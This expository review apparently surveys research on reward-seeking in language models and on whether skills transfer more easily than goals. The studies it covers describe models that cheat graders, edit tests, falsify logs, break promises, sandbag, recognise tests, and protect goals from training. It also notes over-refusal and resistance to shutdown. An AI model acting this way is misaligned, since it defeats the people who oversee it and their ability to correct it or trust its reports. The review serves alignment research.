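*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's goal is to please its grader or to do what its developers intended, by changing what the model believes about the grader. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, did not simply state the grader's preferences in a prompt, because a capable model might have disbelieved them or suspected a test.

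Instead, the researchers fine-tuned models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and training manuals. One copy of a model read that the grader rewards a certain style of code and that OpenAI's leadership wants the opposite style. Another copy read the same kinds of documents with the preferences swapped. Both copies then did the same programming tasks. If A and B are the two styles, the measure is

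grader gap = (rate of A when the grader wants A and leadership wants B) − (rate of A when the grader wants B and leadership wants A).

If the first copy uses style A 80% of the time and the second uses it 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points. A model that ignores both parties has a gap near zero, and one that sides with leadership has a negative gap. In other comparisons, users or a fictional European law replaced leadership.

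The styles were deliberately trivial, such as using single or double quotation marks, which left the models little other reason to prefer one. The documents described what each party wanted but never how AI systems responded, so the models had no behaviour to imitate.

The two parties had to disagree because a model may otherwise assume that they want the same thing. In an early trial, the team used a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership and taught it only that European law required a certain style. The model concluded that leadership must support the law and adopted the style.

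To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model GPT-OSS-120B, one to please the grader, one to please leadership and one to please users. The measure correctly identified the first two. The version trained to please users favoured them on short Python tasks but leaned slightly towards the grader on the other three sets of tasks. The original model already favoured the grader, and the team thinks the training to please users was the least effective.

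### How o3 changed during training

The main experiment used four copies of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points during reinforcement learning that taught it skills. None had received safety training. The team fine-tuned each copy in 36 ways, covering every pair of parties and every style, and tested the results on 14 sets of programming tasks.

On average, the grader gap grew as training went on, whether the grader was set against leadership, users or European law. Gaps between the other parties changed much less, so the later copies were not simply more willing to obey whoever the documents described. The growth was clear on short Python tasks but smaller and less certain on some other tasks.

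The researchers then replaced coding style with honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to complete its task. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Copy of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing and leadership wants honesty | Believes the grader rewards honesty and leadership wants the task finished | Difference |
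|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

When the late copy believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it broke its promise less often than the early one. Training had made the model's honesty depend much more on what it believed the grader rewarded, rather than simply making it more dishonest. The team found the same pattern in a test that tempted the model to falsify reports to a regulator.

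Training that rewards cheating also increased the gap. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied versions of GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5 that had learned to edit the tests meant to check their programs. On one coding style, the average grader gap was 86 points for the cheating version of GPT-OSS and 33 for the original. For Kimi, the gaps were 15 and 2. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models had apparently learned something broader than how to edit them.

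These results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model give more weight to its grader's preferences. They are weaker evidence that training on many environments does so, because the experiment didn't vary the number of environments and the late copy of o3 had also received more training. A direct test would train two copies with equal amounts of reinforcement learning, one in ten environments and the other in a thousand, and compare their grader gaps. It could also vary the number of scoring methods, to test whether one general motive replaces a collection of narrower ones.

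The evidence about o3 comes from a single run, and most of the tasks were short. The team also had to revise its documents many times before the method worked, so a gap of zero in a new model might only mean that the documents failed. Some documents may have been more convincing than others, which could bias the size of a gap but wouldn't easily explain why the gap grew during training. The method can't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that uses it to gain power, because both follow the grader.

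### More cheating after reasoning training

If training teaches models to pursue scores in general, they should also exploit flawed scoring in settings unlike their training. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested this in eight settings, five of which involved no coding.

In one setting, a customer service agent was supposed to send every customer a link for rating its work, and the researchers checked whether it left out the link more often for rude customers. In another, a sales agent could reach its quota only by recording invalid sales. In a third, the model had to summarise several articles, one of which was missing. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the scoring program, saw that it checked little more than the format, and invented a summary.

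All the leading models tested cheated at least sometimes in most of the settings. Grok 4 cheated most, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 cheated least. These models date from 2025, so the ranking may not apply to current ones.

The team also compared four open models before and after reinforcement learning that taught them to reason at length. The rate of cheating increased in all four, by 32% to 170%. On average, it rose by 301% in the coding settings, to about four times the earlier rate, and by 43% in the others. The training had used many mathematics and coding problems, so the tendency to cheat seems to have spread to kinds of tasks the models hadn't practised, but much more weakly.

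Part of the increase may come from improved skill, since some models couldn't get far enough in the more complicated settings to cheat before the training. The researchers also had no access to the training data, so they couldn't tell whether the models had earned reward by cheating during training or had picked up a style of reasoning that makes cheating more likely.

Some apparent cheating may have been a misunderstanding. The sales agent's usual instructions were only to "avoid" large discounts. When stricter instructions forbade these discounts and other invalid sales, cheating fell almost to zero, even though the agent still had a quota to meet. An agent pursuing its quota by any available means would have kept cheating. Explicit prohibitions worked less well in the coding settings, where training had increased cheating the most.

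### Reasoning about the grader

OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) examines o3's written reasoning during the same kind of skills training. *Metagaming* here means reasoning about scoring or oversight that isn't part of the scenario's story. For example, when o3 faced an impossible programming task, it considered whether hidden tests might detect its workaround for the requirements.

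In tests of alignment, the share of runs in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although its training included no alignment environments. The model never voiced this suspicion in tests of skill, but metagaming, or broader reasoning about scoring and oversight, increased in both kinds of test. Longer reasoning can't fully explain the increase, because in a test about falsifying logs, metagaming rose while the reasoning stayed about the same length.

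OpenAI observed very little successful reward hacking in the training environments during this period. This bears on the argument about wrong scores because it suggests that metagaming can grow even when a model is seldom rewarded for exploiting flaws in scoring. Thinking about what a grader checks may also help a model work out what an ambiguous task requires. However, OpenAI can count only the hacking it detects, so unnoticed flaws might have contributed to the growth in metagaming. OpenAI also found no sign of the malicious character that some models adopt after learning to cheat.

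Safety training had mixed effects. The team compared the late copy of o3 with the released model:

- On the impossible programming task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%.
- In a test that gave the model a reason to underperform, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and deliberate underperformance rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.
- In the log test, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and falsification fell from 95.2% to 0.7%.

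OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model's apparent success on the log test came from learning to be honest for good reasons or only from no longer writing about oversight. Written metagaming is rare in ordinary use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.03% of replies in a sample of ChatGPT traffic.

A model can also take its grader into account without writing about it. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8 contained internal signs of grader awareness, even though neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing similar signals changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward. The changes were mostly to style and presentation, so this is evidence that models adapt to graders but not that they would act harmfully to satisfy one.

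### When a model recognises a test

Good behaviour on a test is weaker evidence of good intentions when a model can recognise the test. Suppose a well-intentioned model passes 99% of honesty tests, while a reward-seeking model passes 99% of the tests it recognises but only 50% of those it doesn't. If the reward-seeking model never recognises a test, each pass multiplies the odds that a model is well-intentioned by 0.99/0.50, or 1.98. Ten independent passes multiply them by more than 900.

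If the reward-seeking model recognises 90% of the tests, it passes 94.1% of them. Each pass then multiplies the odds by only 1.05, so ten passes multiply them by about 1.7. If it recognises every test, even a thousand passes provide no evidence.

This is a practical problem for attempts to measure reward-seeking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), OpenAI's summary of the experiments on o3, includes a case where the late copy of o3 revealed that it was seeking reward. A user asked for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. The model answered 4. In the full paper, Højmark and colleagues describe a more ambiguous case. They gave GPT-5.5 a prompt in which the grader and the users preferred different styles of code. The model treated the prompt as a test and used the style that users preferred. It could have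 been acting out of loyalty to users, or making a better guess about what the real grader would reward.

Bad behaviour can be ambiguous too. OpenAI notes that a model may correctly recognise an alignment test but wrongly conclude that passing requires following a dangerous instruction. Planting opposite beliefs avoids some of these problems, because the task itself doesn't state what the grader wants. But a more capable model might notice that someone had altered its beliefs and hide its preferences.

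### Protecting a goal from training

A model that understands its training may also try to influence how training changes it. Apollo Research's *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (October 2026) reports that one language model sometimes considers how its actions in training shape its later behaviour.

A model that reasons this way doesn't necessarily want reward for its own sake. Like Carlsmith's schemers, it could earn reward now to protect a goal that extends beyond the current task, whether that goal is good or bad. For example, if it had picked up a proxy goal early in training, it could do whatever scores well in each new environment so that training wouldn't change that goal. Its developers would see it succeed in every environment, and adding more environments wouldn't correct the goal because the model would score well in those too.

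## Are there general reasons for skills to transfer more easily than goals?

An agent that earned reward only to protect its goal would grow more skilled with every new environment while its goal stayed the same. Some researchers expect a similar result from ordinary training, even if the agent has no such plan. They think almost any demanding task makes an agent more competent, while only carefully designed scoring gives it the intended goal. Others think goals are easier to train than skills, at least for language models.

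### Why skills might have the advantage

Soares (2022) argues in *A central AI alignment problem* that capabilities will generalize better than alignment once AI systems can work far outside their training. An agent learns the same lessons about forming accurate beliefs and making effective plans from very different tasks, because the same facts and logic apply to all of them. Soares compares general competence to a well that systems slide into from many starting points. But a competent planner can pursue any goal, so becoming competent does not determine which goal a system has. He sees no equally strong pull towards the goal its designers intended.

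Part of the argument is that an AI can discover errors in its beliefs more easily than errors in its goals. Suppose Alice's assistant believes that a restaurant closes at eleven, but it closes at nine. The booking fails, and the assistant has a reason to find out why, whatever its goal is. Now suppose its goal is to book restaurants, not to arrange meetings as Alice prefers. The booking succeeds, so by the assistant's own standard nothing has gone wrong. If it reviewed its goals, it would judge them by the goals it already had. The correction has to come from someone who knows what was intended, such as Alice, who could complain, or a grader, who could give a low score.

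Badly built environments may also teach skills better than goals. Suppose a programming environment gives full marks to one wrong solution in ten. An agent trained in it will still learn to read code, find the relevant files and keep track of a long task. Working out how to fool the tests may even teach it more about software. But the same flaw can teach it to aim at passing tests instead of fixing programs. If this is typical, imprecise training can be enough to teach skills but not the intended goals.

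This would strengthen Ngo and colleagues' warning that an agent could use better predictions to pursue a wrong goal. Their example is PlaNet, a 2018 agent that uses one learned model to predict the results of its actions and another to estimate rewards. Practice in any environment with the same physics could improve the predictions, but would improve the reward estimates only where the rewards reflected what the designers wanted.

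The experiments on skills don't fit the image of a well neatly. Xi and colleagues' larger model got worse at online shopping after training in BabyAI, although it had up to 20 turns in each attempt to correct its mistakes, so feedback from the environment evidently doesn't always correct a skill. Training on hundreds of environments brought steadier gains, so the argument may apply better to broad training than to narrow training. Scoring can also correct a goal with only a few examples, as it did in CoinRun when a few levels had a moved coin.

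Soares also claims that competence will undo good conduct that training has already produced. Almost any goal is easier to achieve if the agent keeps running, so a capable planner has a reason to resist being shut down, even if its developers trained it to accept shutdown. The record so far doesn't show a steady decline of this kind. Recent Claude models are more capable than Claude Opus 4 and do much better on the blackmail test. But Soares predicted that models would improve on such measures before the change came, and he admits that people who doubt him now will probably keep doubting until it is too late. This makes his claim very hard to test on current systems.

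### The analogy with evolution

Soares's main example is human evolution, a comparison that Langosco and colleagues also drew. Human intelligence still works in cities and laboratories, far from the surroundings it evolved in, but human behaviour has drifted away from what selection favoured. People invented contraception, and they didn't adopt genetic fitness as their goal even once they understood it.

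The AI researcher Quintin Pope replied in 2023 that evolution is a poor model of AI training. Natural selection acts on genes, which shape how a brain learns and what it finds rewarding. People learn most of what they know and value during their own lifetimes, and selection can't directly adjust what they learn. AI training, by contrast, changes the network that acts. Pope also argued that because people today grew up in modern surroundings, they are more like a second network trained on different data than like a trained network moved to a new environment.

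One reader of Soares's post asked whether raising a child should also count as an example of developing intelligence. The reader also pointed out that any solution to the alignment problem will exploit some difference between AI development and evolution, so the example of evolution can't show which proposals will fail. Soares acknowledges that people, unlike natural selection, can foresee problems and change their training methods.

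These replies weaken the analogy as a prediction, but they leave open the possibility it illustrates, that selecting for a result can produce an agent that pursues something else. The CoinRun experiments show this more directly, because training changed the acting network itself and the agent still learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin.

### What a capable agent has to know

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) gives a mathematical form to the idea that different tasks teach the same lessons. It proves that an agent competent at a wide enough range of goals must have learned a *world model*, a way to predict the results of its actions. The proof applies to any such agent, however its developers built and trained it.

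In their setup, P is the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. The agent receives a goal as an input, along with what has happened so far, and chooses an action. A goal is a sequence of up to *n* steps, such as fetching a part and then fitting it, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent counts as competent if its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Its choices then determine an estimate P̂ of every such probability, with an error of at most

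|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

The proof extracts these estimates by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose pulling a lever sometimes opens a door. With its first action, the agent commits to one of two goals, that the door opens at most 30 times in 100 pulls or that it opens more than 30 times. A competent agent picks the more likely one. An experimenter can work out roughly how often the lever works by varying the number 30 and seeing where the agent's choice switches.

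If the true probability is 0.5 and the agent does at least half as well as possible on goals of up to 101 steps, the estimate is off by at most 0.1. If the agent does that well on goals of up to 10,001 steps, the estimate is off by at most 0.01. So even a fairly unreliable agent must have learned a lot about its environment if it can handle very long tasks.

The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, that its rules stay the same, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the agent sees the whole environment, though *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of it. The theorem doesn't cover agents that pursue only immediate results, because they can act perfectly without a world model. In a small experiment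 with 20 states and 5 actions, the agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the competence condition. Richens and colleagues could still recover a fairly accurate model from these agents because they did well on average.

The theorem implies nothing similar about which goal an agent will adopt, because the goal is an input. The same agent would pursue the opposite goal just as competently if given it. The theorem assumes the agent carries out whatever task it receives, and has no bearing on the agent's standing values or final motive. Richens and colleagues also stress that they prove only that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan.

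The theorem covers new goals in a single environment, so it doesn't show that skills transfer between environments either. For example, a perfect model of BabyAI's grid contains nothing about online shops. An earlier paper by Richens and Everitt (2024) studied agents that can adapt when the environment changes. Such agents need to know more, including what causes what.

### Is judging easier than acting?

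Most environments where language models work involve people. A model that can achieve many different goals there presumably has to predict what people will welcome or resent, and so has to learn a good deal about what they value. Beren Millidge's *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024) draws on this kind of knowledge to argue the opposite of Soares's claim.

Millidge argues that judging whether an outcome is good is easier than bringing it about. Checking a proof, for example, is usually easier than finding one, and young children know what they want long before they can get it. Developers often train language models with a *reward model*, a learned grader that predicts which answers people would prefer, and this grader can be a small addition to the main model. Millidge thinks a small addition is enough because the main model has already learned about human values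 from text, where people discuss them constantly. A cautious system can also treat any outcome it is unsure about as bad, but uncertainty about how to act is harder to deal with.

If Millidge is right, the intended goal may not be such a small target for a language model. Suppose training favours simple goals, so that a goal that takes L bits to specify starts with a weight proportional to 2^(−L). For an agent that starts with no concepts, "go right" might take 10 bits fewer than "get the coin", which would give it about 1,000 times the weight. A language model already has a concept of honesty, so specifying honesty as a goal may only require pointing to that concept. But the model also has a concept of seeming honest, which may take just as few bits to point to. Real networks follow this rule only loosely, but the example shows why knowing about values doesn't determine which ones a model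 will act on.

Learned graders don't always generalize well either. *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023) tested reward models on 69 kinds of change between training and test data. The reward models did not learn by default to judge whether an answer followed instructions, and instead favoured personas that resembled internet text. Methods that used the reward models' internal representations did better but still often failed. Training a grader on good judgements therefore doesn't guarantee good judgement elsewhere, though newer models may be better judges.

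A model can also recognise the right standard but not follow it, as Claude Opus 4.7 did with the limits of its permission and the AI dispatcher did with its charter. Millidge's argument therefore applies much better to what models know than to what they do. He acknowledges part of this problem. He says he doesn't fully understand how training instils values in the parts of a system that act without explicit planning, and he warns that an agent may find and exploit weaknesses in its reward model.

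OpenAI's trait-trained model behaved better partly because it refused more often, but refusing a harmless request doesn't help the user.

In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, Steven Byrnes traces part of the disagreement to assumptions about how much autonomy AI systems will have. If people check what a system does, it helps that outcomes are easy to judge. A system that learns and acts mostly by itself would still find out when its plans fail, but would get much less feedback on its goals. Byrnes is mostly pessimistic, though he suggests some approaches that might work.

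### Can one character carry its values everywhere?

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives a different reason to expect values to transfer. If training selects one of the characters a language model can imitate, that character's other traits should appear in situations the training examples didn't cover. In one experiment the paper discusses, a model that had learned to use outdated names for birds also said that the United States has 38 states, as someone in the nineteenth century might.

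Marks and colleagues expect training to reuse these characters because adapting something the model already has is simpler than creating new goal-directed behaviour. They also cite researchers who found a pattern of activity inside the networks that distinguishes the assistant from other characters. The same pattern existed before the models were trained as assistants, when it seemed to represent helpful, professional people.

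Preferences can appear outside the assistant's own replies. In one experiment, a user's message offered two tasks, one harmless and one harmful, and said that a coin flip would decide between them. The message broke off just before the result, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue it. The model wrote the result that led to the harmless task 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. The same tendency appeared across 50 versions of the test. Before its training as an assistant, the model usually gave the two results about equal odds. This suggests that preferences can spread very widely. It also complicates the idea that they belong to a single character, since the model was writing the user's words.

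Good conduct spread from health conversations to other subjects, as the persona selection model would predict. Li and colleagues' finding that the same chats about cheese led to different values after different documents also fits that model, although the attempt to replicate the finding had mixed results.

The gap between chat and agentic settings is harder to explain. If the assistant is one stable character, it should behave as well with tools as without them. The effect of the AI's name in Kutasov and colleagues' tests suggests that the model may have taken on a different character. That explanation is consistent with the persona selection model but makes it less useful for prediction, because developers would need to know in advance which character each new setting will bring out. Some models also refused in writing and made a forbidden tool call in the same run, which is strange for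 a single character.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour its character explains. They describe a system that might learn to switch characters whenever a user gets bored, and so in effect pursue the user's attention even if none of its characters wanted it. They also expect that much more reinforcement learning could create goals that don't come from any character. But they had not noticed their account becoming less accurate during 2025, when developers greatly expanded this kind of training. o3 gave growing weight to its grader's preferences, which could mean that the assistant had become a character who wants high marks or that a separate drive had developed. The measurements are consistent with both.

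Good behaviour may not require a humanlike character. In *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Joe Carlsmith considers whether today's models behave well because of a complicated mix of strange drives. If so, he argues, similar drives might produce equally good or better behaviour in more powerful systems. He compares this to image classifiers, which make mistakes no person would, but can still be reliable enough. The comparison is reassuring only if new situations resemble those where the drives have already produced good behaviour. Experimenters can check an image classifier's mistakes against known answers, but a model's drives may matter most in situations nobody has tested.

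### Where the premises hold

The arguments on both sides depend heavily on what a system has learned before reinforcement learning. Agents that learn a game from scratch have no human characters or values to draw on, so the case that skills transfer more easily than goals is stronger for them than for language models.

| Premise | Agents trained from scratch on games | Language models |
|---|---|---|
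| Varied tasks build general skills | Holds with enough levels or games | Often holds with hundreds of environments, but not reliably with a few |
| Ordinary tasks leave the goal open | Holds, as when the coin was always at the end of the level | Holds when the examples are ambiguous, though earlier training can influence which goal the model learns |
| The system already knows what people value | Does not hold | Largely holds, but the model may not act on what it knows |
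| A stable character carries values into new settings | Does not apply | Holds in part, since good conduct spread beyond health but often failed to reach agentic settings |
| Greater competence undoes good conduct | Untested | Untested for systems as capable as those Soares has in mind |

These experiments also don't directly test whether flawed environments teach skills more reliably than goals. Researchers could train copies of a model in the same environments, corrupt a different share of the scores for each copy, and measure how quickly skills and honesty on new tasks decline as that share rises. To test whether greater skill makes a model behave worse, they could give several copies the same safety training, train their skills to different levels, and put them in situations where accepting a shutdown would mean leaving a task unfinished. Comparing released models can't answer that question,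 because the more capable ones have usually had better safety training too.
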